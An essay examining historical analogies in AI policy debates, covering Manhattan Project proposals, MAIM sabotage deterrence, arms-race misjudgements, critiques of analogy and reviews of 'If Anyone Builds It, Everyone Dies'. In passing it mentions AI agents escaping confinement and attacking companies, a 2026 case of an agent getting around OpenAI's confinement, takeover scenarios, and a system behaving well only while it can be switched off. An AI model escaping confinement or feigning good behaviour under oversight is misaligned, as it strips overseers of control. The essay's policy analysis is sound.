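The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Annual Report to Congress* (2024) contains the best-known official proposal for racing to build AGI. According to MeriTalk, a news site about government technology, a "Manhattan Project-like program" was the first of its 32 recommendations. The commission defined AGI as systems that are at least as good as people in every cognitive domain and would "usurp the sharpest human minds at every task". It wanted long-term contracts for AI companies and priority for the project in defence supply.

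Michael Kuiken, one of the commissioners, told Axios (2025) that everyone seemed to be heading towards AGI and that it was critical for the United States to get there first. He said that the project would require government contracts with AI companies and that the commission had left the details to the executive branch. Kuiken also mentioned the Apollo programme, which has a different implication from the atomic bomb because reaching the moon first gave the United States little power over the Soviet Union.

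Gibbons argues that the Manhattan Project framing is misdirecting policy, and that the government needs time to deal with the threats from advanced AI. One problem with the framing is that Leslie Groves, who ran the project, was building a weapon that stayed under government control, whereas AI companies build products and release them. In a Foreign Affairs essay that Gibbons quotes, Ankit Panda and Christopher LaRoche write that nuclear weapons have "no comparable analog to the public release" of a capability that anyone can use and improve. Unlike Groves, those racing to build AGI would therefore also have to decide quickly who may use it.

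Gibbons accepts part of the nuclear analogy. The American president can order a nuclear launch without anyone else's approval, which makes many Americans uneasy. Members of Congress have introduced bills to limit the president's power to use nuclear weapons first, and some other nuclear-armed countries require more than one person to agree to a launch. Similarly, the heads of a few AI companies decide which models to release. Gibbons notes that a launch could kill millions of people within half an hour, while a model does harm later, through the people who misuse it. Requiring a second person's approval is more practical for AI, because nobody has to decide on a release in half an hour.

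Secrecy would also be harder than in 1942. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* argues that a rival could detect a superintelligence project from its energy use and the movements of well-known researchers. Even the Manhattan Project leaked to Soviet spies. If a rival believed the project would give the United States a decisive military advantage, it might attack before the project was finished. The Soviet Union could not have done that in 1944, since it was America's ally and had no missiles that could reach the Manhattan Project's plants in Tennessee.

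LaRoche and Panda (2026) argue in a podcast episode, *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, that governing AI at home is harder and more urgent than building international frameworks, as it was for nuclear weapons.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, prefer the analogy of Cold War deterrence. They argue that a country that tries to build superintelligence alone threatens every other country, whether or not it can control the system. Its rivals therefore have good reason to sabotage the project by secretly spoiling its training runs, launching cyberattacks on its computers or, in the extreme case, bombing its data centres. If every country expects such sabotage, none should try to build superintelligence alone. The paper also repeats the doubtful story that Leo Szilard thought of the chain reaction the day after Ernest Rutherford's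 speech, but its proposal does not depend on it.

They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction (MAD), in which each side can destroy the other even after being attacked. They think MAIM already describes the great powers' position, but that keeping it stable would require countries to explain in advance what would provoke them and how they would respond, put data centres far from cities, and let rivals see enough of those centres to avoid mistakes.

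MAIM has one advantage over MAD. A threat to ruin a rival's training run is much easier to believe than a threat to destroy its cities, because destroying the cities would bring destruction in return. But some other differences between the two kinds of deterrence make MAIM less reliable.

MAIM would stop a country from developing a weapon rather than punish it for using one, as MAD does, so its nearest nuclear precedents are attacks on unfinished projects. In 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed a reactor that Iraq was building near Baghdad. Scholars still disagree about whether the attack delayed an Iraqi bomb or persuaded Saddam Hussein to start a larger and more secret programme. Hendrycks and colleagues cannot use the long peace between nuclear powers as evidence for a policy of sabotage, because that peace depended on the threat of retaliation.

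Spare copies strengthen deterrence under mutual assured destruction (MAD) but weaken it under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), which relies on the threat of sabotage. Suppose a country has 100 warheads and a surprise attack would destroy each one with a probability of 95%, independently of the others. The chance that none survives is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%, so the attacker should expect retaliation. Now suppose a country trains its AI at three separate sites, and sabotage would succeed at each with a probability of 80%, again independently. The chance of stopping all three is 0.8³, or about 51%, compared with 80% if there were only one site.

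Someone also has to decide when to act. A nuclear explosion is unmistakable, but a dangerous training run may look much like an ordinary one from outside. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024), AI's main differences from nuclear weapons include the difficulty of observing it and the lack of a clear line between its civilian and military uses. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that defining thresholds and watching rival projects are "wicked" problems, which have no clean technical solution. If the threshold is too low, countries will attack harmless projects, and if it is too high, they may act too late.

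The two kinds of deterrence could also interfere with each other. Pimpale (2026) points out in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that MAD works only while each side's weapons can survive a first strike. A country with a large lead in AI might be able to find and destroy its rival's weapons. *Superintelligence Strategy* gives the example of a "transparent ocean", in which AI reveals hidden submarines. A country that feared this would have a stronger motive for sabotage and less time to consider whether its fear was justified.

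Despite these objections, Hendrycks and colleagues may be right that governments would consider sabotage, whether or not anyone recommends it. The comparison with MAD supports that prediction better than it supports the hope that the result would be stable.

### The race against Germany and the missile gap

A government's decision to sprint or to threaten sabotage depends on what it believes about its rival. In *Are you really in a race?*, Belfield (2022) argues that in two famous cases the best-informed people in the United States misjudged the country's rival and sped up a dangerous technology as a result.

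The atomic scientists believed they were racing Hitler. In June 1942 the German leadership decided against a large bomb programme because it expected a bomb to take three or four years, too late to affect the war, and needed the labour and materials for other weapons. The American project grew to full size from that summer onwards, so it spent most of its money after Germany had made that decision.

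The second case is the "missile gap" of the late 1950s. American intelligence predicted that the Soviet Union would have several hundred intercontinental missiles by 1961 at the latest. Ellsberg was then an analyst at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the air force. He was so sure of the danger that he declined to join RAND's pension plan. In 1961 a new estimate put the Soviet total at four, when the United States had about forty. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had boasted that his factories turned out missiles "like sausages", and American analysts had believed him.

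Belfield adds two smaller examples. In the mid-1950s the United States built up a fleet of more than 2,500 bombers, partly in response to estimates that the Soviet Union had hundreds of long-range bombers. The Soviet Union produced only 93 of the type that worried the Americans, and those could not reach the continental United States. In the 1970s the Soviet Union made a similar mistake about biological weapons. It assumed the Americans would cheat on the treaty banning them, and secretly built the largest such programme in history, although President Nixon had closed the American one.

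Belfield suggests that without the fear of Germany, the bomb might have been built roughly a decade later, perhaps after Stalin's death in 1953, when an agreement to control it might have been easier. Belfield acknowledges that this is speculation, and it assumes that the Soviet Union would not have built a bomb first and that Stalin's successors would have accepted inspectors.

### Whether the fear was reasonable

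One reader of Belfield's essay objected that it was written with hindsight. In 1939 German chemists had just discovered fission, and nobody in America knew what the German government would do with it. The reader argued that if there was a fair chance Hitler would get the bomb first, the scientists were right to help build one, even though he turned out not to be trying. Belfield largely agreed, and had already written that the scientists were "arguably right, ex ante", meaning given what they knew then.

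We can put the reader's argument in a simple form. Let p be the probability that the rival is racing, L the harm if the rival wins because we held back, and C the harm that our own racing causes. If racing would prevent the rival's victory, it is worthwhile when:

p × L > C

Suppose L is 100 on some scale of harm. If p is 50%, racing is worthwhile as long as C, the harm it does, is less than 50 units. If better information lowers p to 5%, the limit falls to 5 units. The scientists of 1939 thought p was high and L was enormous, and they thought of C mainly as money and effort.

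The rule gives a different result for AI if one accepts the warnings about losing control. A superintelligence that nobody controls would harm the country that built it as much as anyone else, so C could be nearly as large as L. If C is as large as L, racing is never worthwhile, even when the rival is certainly racing. Supporters of racing therefore have to argue that their own country could control the system, and that the rival could not or would misuse it. The history of the bomb does not help them make this argument, because an American bomb could not act on its own against the Americans who built it.

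Racing can also make a rival more likely to race. A government that announces a Manhattan Project for AI gives its rival a reason to start one, and each can then cite the other's project as proof that it was right to start its own.

Belfield's case is stronger when it turns to what people did after new information undercut the reason for a project. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist at Los Alamos, learned in late 1944 that Germany had no bomb programme to deter, and was the only scientist to resign from the project for that reason. Another reader pointed out that Rotblat's colleagues could have learned the same thing. The American missile programme also continued in 1961 despite the estimate that the Soviets had four missiles. These decisions can be criticised without hindsight because the information was available in time. By then, though, thousands of people had built their working lives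 around the projects, and in 1945 the United States was still fighting Japan.

Another reader objected to the choice of cases. Belfield mentions only in passing that governments have also underestimated rivals, as when Americans expected the Soviet Union to need a decade to build a bomb. Belfield replied that the essay was meant to give readers two memorable stories, so that someone who feels pressed to join a sprint will stop and check, and not to show which mistake is more common. The cases serve that purpose because they show that a serious mistake of this kind can happen, but they are too weak to show that China is not racing.

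Checking what a rival is doing is a practical recommendation useful to both sides. *Why policymakers should beware claims of new 'arms races'* (Belfield and Ruhl, Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2022) warns against what the political scientist Charles Glaser calls suboptimal arming, a build-up "poorly matched" to the threats a country faces. It argues that better intelligence about Germany in 1942 could have freed enormous resources for the rest of the war. *Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda and McKeon, 2026) makes a related point about treaties. Governments that cannot see what a rival is doing tend to plan for the worst, and inspections can reduce that uncertainty. Panda considers this one of the few areas where the nuclear comparison still offers useful guidance for AI, though he and McKeon add that the main obstacles to nuclear inspection were political.

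It is unclear how well the American government has checked its beliefs about China. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* argues that the usual story may misrepresent China's priorities. It quotes Samm Sacks, an expert at the think tank New America, on how Washington works: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". The remark explains why a false belief could spread, but it doesn't show that this belief is false, since true warnings about China would attract money for the same reason.

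### Whether warnings speed up what they warn about

Anyone who compares AI to the atomic bomb to frighten a government also tells it that AI may be the world's most powerful weapon. Mallory Stewart, a former American arms control official, told Angry Planet that people who highlight AI's risks have to reach an audience that wants more power from AI. *Today's AI Threat*, from CISAC, a security research centre at Stanford, argues that equating AI with nuclear war could revive the all-or-nothing thinking of the arms race.

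There is some direct evidence that warnings can have this effect. In 2004 the journalist Alan Cullison published a 1999 memo by Ayman al-Zawahiri of al-Qaeda, found on a computer in Kabul. Zawahiri wrote that the group had become aware of biological weapons only when its enemies kept worrying aloud about how easy they were to make. The memo is unusually good evidence because he was writing privately to a colleague and had no reason to flatter the people who gave the warnings. One of Belfield's readers says that Japan began its biological weapons programme for a similar reason, after Westerners wrote about banning such weapons, but gives no source.

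In February 2015, Sam Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. That May, he used reasoning similar to the Einstein letter's in an email to Elon Musk, writing that it was almost certainly impossible to stop people from developing AI and that somebody other than Google should develop it first. He asked whether his firm should start a "Manhattan Project for AI", and in December they announced OpenAI. In 2023, Altman wrote that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone to accelerate AGI, by interesting people in it and helping DeepMind get funding. Altman may have enjoyed saying this about a critic, but his email to Musk was private until a lawsuit made it public.

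We can't tell from either case how much sooner anything happened because of a warning. Al-Qaeda never built an effective biological weapon, and Google was already working on AI when Altman wrote to Musk. To measure the effect, researchers would have to know what the people involved would have done without the warning. They could get closer by copying Khong's method and searching private records for decisions that came soon after a warning and mentioned it. They could also ask early employees and investors what first interested them in AI, though memories of motives are unreliable.

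Researchers would also have to look for warnings that slowed a technology down, or they would find only the ones that backfired. For example, the biologists' letter of 1974 led laboratories to postpone experiments.

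## Arguing by analogy or arguing directly

Some people who take the dangers of AI seriously want fewer analogies of any kind. In 2024 the researcher Matthew Barnett argued that most analogies in warnings about AI mislead people, and that speakers should make specific claims about AI instead. Barnett listed ten examples, including Geoffrey Hinton's remark that an AI takeover would be like a nuclear war because everybody would lose. Other speakers had compared AI to an alien species, an engineered virus and something sorcerers summon through a portal.

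Barnett mainly objected that these images seem to describe how AI will behave, even though the speaker has no worked-out account of that. Speakers also choose the image that suits their conclusion. The researcher Ajeya Cotra had passed on a comparison between training an AI and raising a baby chimpanzee, which may be charming when young but tear off your face as an adult. Barnett asked why the comparison should be to a chimpanzee and not a golden retriever. One chimpanzee is enough to show that a carefully raised creature can turn on its owner, but to show that AI is likely to do so, Cotra would need a reason to think that AI is more like the chimpanzee than the dog.

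A second example was evolution. Natural selection favoured people who passed on their genes, but people ended up wanting many other things, so an AI trained towards one goal might end up with another. Barnett asked why nobody compares AI training with what one person learns in a lifetime. The worry about AI is that a single system will behave well in training and differently afterwards. Barnett also cited Quintin Pope's objection that prehistoric and modern people are not a single system in two situations, because each generation learned in its own surroundings.

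Barnett saw a double standard here. People who fear AI reject the comparison with Google Maps, arguing that nobody designs an AI by writing out what it should do. He agreed, but wanted the comparison with chimpanzees judged just as strictly. Similarly, anyone who dismisses past false alarms because AI is different in kind from everything before it has the same reason to dismiss the comparison with the atomic bomb.

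He did not object to analogies that only explain an idea or show how a speaker pictures it. He also accepted past cases as examples in a reference class, as long as someone looks for all the relevant cases, not just the frightening ones.

Yudkowsky had given a similar warning in 2008, the same year he compared self-improving AI with Fermi's pile. He wrote that a computer chip adds numbers because its makers understood addition, and that it would work just as well if nobody had ever made an abacus. He thought researchers were practising a kind of magic when they expected a network of artificial neurons to be intelligent because the brain is a network of neurons, which earthworms also have.

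Yudkowsky's example is less convincing now that the leading AI systems are networks of artificial neurons. He was right that a resemblance to the brain guaranteed nothing. But he also predicted that nobody would succeed in designing AI without being able to explain how it would produce intelligence, and developers have since built very capable systems that they cannot explain in detail. Researchers who treated the brain as a reason to experiment did better than those who waited for a full explanation.

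### What the critics of analogy leave out

Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky's opponent in the debate about self-improving AI, doubted that anyone could sort similarities into deep and superficial ones. In *Abstraction, Not Analogy*, he gave the example of a hammer. Someone predicting when powered hammers will replace it should look at its cost, its weight and the effort of swinging it. Its colour and texture are irrelevant to that prediction but matter to someone who wants to hang it on a wall. Similarly, Rutherford's fame had no effect on uranium, but it is relevant to how far to trust famous scientists.

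Several readers told Barnett that nobody can stop reasoning from cases. His own essay described a future in which AIs are "born directly into our society", fill roles shaped for humans, and offer friendship to hundreds of millions of people. One reader complained that this made AIs sound like children, and that an open comparison with children would have been easier to check. Barnett answered that he had marked the passage as a deliberately evocative picture, not an argument. That is a fair defence of the essay, but the exchange suggests his advice is hard to follow.

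The advice to argue directly is hardest to follow when there is no agreed model to argue from. Barnett called his picture a straightforward extrapolation of current trends, but a reader pointed out that this was also an intuition without a mechanism behind it. Predicting superintelligence from today's chatbots is a comparison too, and it may be riskier than comparing superintelligence to aliens, because it feels natural and so encourages confidence, while most people know that they know nothing about aliens. Barnett replied that "alien" brings its own assumptions, such as a Hollywood species bent on extermination.

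Analogies are most clearly useful against a bad general argument. Suppose somebody says that AI is safe because the tools people build never do anything their makers did not intend. The Castle Bravo bomb, which exploded with two and a half times the expected force, refutes that claim, even if it has little in common with AI. In a related example from *Analogy Bank for AI Safety*, a speaker argues that governments should regulate AI because, like cigarettes, it might do more harm than good. A listener who thinks that governments should never restrict a legal product must either object to the rules on cigarettes too or explain what makes AI different. The comparison does not show that regulating AI would work, and the essay warns against mistaking analogies for "load-bearing warrants", or reasons the conclusion depends on.

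An analogy can also suggest a guess to test. A reader of *Failure by Analogy*, Yudkowsky's sequel to the 2008 warning, said he would not be ashamed to reason from birds to a flying machine with flapping wings, as long as he then tested it. Inventors who did this learned from their tests that they were right to use wings but wrong to make them flap.

### A popular book as a test

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, uses many historical cases in its warning, and two of them serve quite different purposes.

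The first analogy is to a space probe. Engineers can only approximate the conditions on Mars before a spacecraft gets there, and they cannot go and repair it if they have made a mistake. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, opened his review with the Mars Polar Lander, which cost more than a hundred million dollars and was lost in 1999. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that controlling a superintelligence would be like the hardest space missions, but harder, because rocket scientists can at least rely on precise engineering.

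This comparison states its causal link, as a good analogy should. A hidden fault is fatal when tests differ from the real conditions and nobody can try again. The dispute is over whether people could try again with AI. Collier, in *More Was Possible*, a review published in Asterisk magazine in September 2025, objected that the claim that humanity gets only "one shot" depends on AI jumping suddenly from harmless to overwhelming. Most researchers in the field expect future systems to resemble present ones enough for people to learn from today's mistakes. Yudkowsky replied to an earlier version of the review that his argument does not depend on a sudden jump, and Collier disagreed.

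Collier is right that the book needs to argue for this point, and what happened to a lander cannot establish it. But gradual progress would not completely remove the problem. A system might behave well for as long as people could switch it off, and then only a system they could no longer switch off would really test their methods. The space probe analogy is useful because it shows exactly what the two sides need to argue about.

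The second case is alchemy. *Resources for Chapter 11*, on the book's website, gives the chapter's title as "An Alchemy, Not a Science". Yudkowsky and Soares write that optimistic researchers sound like alchemists announcing "grand philosophical principles" for turning lead into gold, not like engineers who respect a problem. They use the comparison to argue that the field is not ready to control a superintelligence.

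Collier answered in a footnote that this gets alchemists wrong. Early modern alchemical texts are "painfully specific", and Isaac Newton wrote about alchemy much as he wrote about physics. If so, alchemists failed because no chemical procedure can turn lead into gold, however carefully it is recorded, and not because they wrote vaguely. The corrected comparison might worry AI researchers more than the original, since it implies that good laboratory habits are not enough without the right theory. It would also need much more support, because someone would have to show that present methods of controlling AI cannot work, just as chemistry could not make gold.

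Reviewers disagreed about whether all these cases helped. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who read a draft, liked the lessons from the Wright brothers, the Second World War and Chernobyl, and called Yudkowsky's fondness for parables one of the most charming features of his writing. Aaronson thought doom was much less certain than the book claims, and suspected practical bottlenecks would slow an AI that tried to take over the world. He still thought a reader who accepted a quarter of the book would want governments to be more cautious. Another admirer, in *Book Review*, called the book the best long explanation of the danger but wanted to add "probably" to the title.

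A review in India's World picked out the story of Thomas Midgley, the inventor of leaded petrol, who took a holiday to recover from lead poisoning and then returned to promote the fuel as safe. His career shows that a clever person can go on defending a dangerous product, but it does not help settle whether the book's own advice is "wisdom—or alarmism", which the reviewer could not decide.

Others found the book evasive. In *Review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a reader said they had hoped for a detailed account of how modern AI works and why it might be dangerous, but did not get one. Collier called the book's thesis "selectively permeable to evidence". For example, the book argues that AI will have strange goals because developers now train AI systems instead of designing them by hand, but Yudkowsky had reached the same conclusion in 2006, when he expected people to design them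 by hand. 80,000 Hours' *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?* lists "Unfalsifiable stories of doom", an essay Barnett co-wrote, among critiques of the book.

*I enjoyed most of IABIED* makes the narrower objection that the book often limits its claim to AI built with techniques like today's, but its title and much of its discussion drop that condition. People who retell the "moonshine" story usually drop Rutherford's qualifier about "present knowledge" in the same way.

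Yudkowsky and Soares have defended the fictional takeover in the middle of the book. In *Resources for Part II* they say that stories can be compelling "in ways that dry reason cannot", but warn readers against fixing on one narrative, because a scenario strings together many choices that each seem plausible. If a story has ten independent steps, each with an 80% chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. This counts against the particular story but not against the general danger, which could come about in other ways.

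### Known, unclear and presumed

In *Thinking in Time* (1986), Richard Neustadt and Ernest May, who taught a Harvard course on how officials use history, offered a remedy for bad analogies that does not require giving up analogies. They noticed that officials in a crisis tend to ask what to do before they have established what is going on, and that a familiar comparison makes this easier. In their procedure, the official first sorts beliefs about the present situation into what is known, unclear, and presumed, and only then writes down how the past case resembles the present and how it differs.

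They added a question named after Russell Alexander, an adviser on the 1976 swine flu campaign, who wanted to know what new evidence would make his colleagues change their plans. An official can ask this question about each item in the "presumed" column. In 1976 the spread of the virus beyond one army base belonged in that column, but it felt like a known fact because people remembered the 1918 pandemic.

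The procedure is quick and needs no theory of analogy, which makes it practical for busy people. It does not show which differences matter, so users still need to check whether a difference breaks the causal link in the source case. It also begins after the case has been chosen, so it cannot correct a poor choice. An official can carefully compare AI with fission without considering whether another comparison would be more useful.

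### Several cases or a better one

Using several source cases makes it easier to notice what each of them hides. No single precedent resembles AI in every respect that matters to a government, and different cases suit different questions:

| Question about AI | Source case | Where the comparison fails |
|---|---|---|
| Could experts dismiss something that soon works? | Nuclear fission | Physicists could soon test whether uranium would sustain a chain reaction |
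| Will countries pay for precautions that mostly benefit others? | Climate change | Climate scientists agree far more about the danger |
| Who gains when machines replace workers? | The Industrial Revolution | It mainly changed manufacturing, over many decades |
| How does a general-purpose technology spread? | Electricity | It needed new wires to every building, while AI uses existing networks |

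The choice of analogy can change the conclusion. Electrification caused little fear of mass unemployment, because factories were mostly replacing one kind of mechanical power with another. In the early Industrial Revolution, machines did replace workers, and wages stagnated for about fifty years while the owners of capital prospered. Someone who compared AI only with electrification might therefore overlook its effect on wages.

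More cases do not necessarily add evidence, since one person can pick four that all point the same way. A better habit, suggested by a reader of Barnett's essay, is to present a second plausible comparison alongside the favourite and explain why the favourite is closer. Cotra, for example, would have had to explain why her comparison was closer than the golden retriever.

Other writers try to replace a poor comparison with one that fits better. Daniel Zimmer and Johanna Rodehau-Noack argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) that AI is more like nuclear winter than nuclear war. In a nuclear winter, smoke from burning cities would block sunlight and ruin harvests, so people could starve in countries that no bomb had hit. Zimmer and Rodehau-Noack think AI is already disrupting societies in a similarly indirect way, as disinformation spreads distrust, social media algorithms increase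 polarisation, and fake images and recordings weaken people's shared sense of what is real.

The new comparison suggests different precautions. A government that fears only a nuclear explosion will concentrate on preventing a launch, while one that fears nuclear winter may also store food. For AI, that would mean trying to prevent a single disaster and also making institutions better able to withstand damage.

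The nuclear winter analogy fits only some of the harms people fear from AI. It suits the slow spread of distrust much better than Amodei's fear of a swarm of agents taking over the internet within a year. Even so, a nuclear winter would begin with a war, a sudden event that has no equivalent in disinformation. Nuclear winter has also never happened. Scientists know it from computer models, so it cannot provide a record of how things turned out, which is what people usually want from a historical case.

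### A fission appeal, rewritten

Here is a short appeal of the usual kind, composed for this purpose:

> In 1933 Ernest Rutherford, a leading nuclear physicist, called atomic power moonshine. The next day Leo Szilard conceived of the nuclear chain reaction that made the atomic bomb possible, and twelve years later an atomic bomb destroyed Hiroshima. Today famous scientists dismiss the danger of superintelligence. They are making Rutherford's mistake, and this time it will kill everyone. Governments must ban superintelligence now.

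Neustadt and May's first step is to sort the facts. They would begin with the present, but the past needs sorting as well:

| | AI today | Atomic energy in 1933 |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Leading researchers disagree about the danger. AI agents have escaped from confinement and attacked other companies. | Rutherford dismissed atomic power. Proton beams used far more energy than they released. |
| Unclear | Can developers confine a much stronger system? How much does AI speed up its own improvement? | Did Rutherford limit his remark to existing methods? On what day did Szilard have his idea? |
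| Presumed | Somebody will soon build superintelligence, it will escape control, and a ban would stop it. | Szilard had a workable answer to Rutherford in 1933. |

The second step is to compare the two cases. They are alike in these ways:

- A leading researcher dismissed something that other competent researchers took seriously.
- Rutherford's dismissal relied on the limits of existing methods, and so do some dismissals of the danger from AI.
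- Better methods could make either kind of dismissal obsolete.

They differ in these:

- Rutherford doubted that a source of power would work, while today's sceptics doubt that a technology is dangerous.
- In 1933 nobody had a reaction that could be scaled up, whereas companies already have capable AI and are spending heavily to improve it.
- A government destroyed Hiroshima on purpose, while the appeal is about an AI that nobody controls.
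- People survived the atomic bomb.

The second difference makes the warning about AI stronger, since a working technology with rich backers is more likely to advance than an idea without an experiment behind it. The others weaken the appeal, above all its leap from Hiroshima to extinction. The call for a ban depends entirely on the "presumed" row. A version that claims only what the case supports might read:

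In 1933 Ernest Rutherford, a leading nuclear physicist, said that anyone who looked to atoms for power was talking moonshine. He was right about the method he was describing, but nine years later other physicists produced a chain reaction by a different method. Some leading AI researchers now call the danger from superintelligence ridiculous, while others fear it. Rutherford's mistake doesn't show which of them is right, but it is a reason to ask whether a reassuring argument would still hold if the methods changed.

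This version is longer and much less exciting. It leaves out Hiroshima, the coincidence of the next day and the threat of extinction, and it ends with a question for experts instead of a demand that a politician could act on. A campaigner with thirty seconds to speak would probably prefer the original.

The loss may be smaller than it looks, because experiments have found that historical comparisons are no more persuasive than the judgement of present-day experts. A campaigner could follow the revised appeal with evidence about AI, such as the case of the agent that got around OpenAI's confinement in September 2026. The call for a ban would then rest on evidence that listeners could examine and dispute.
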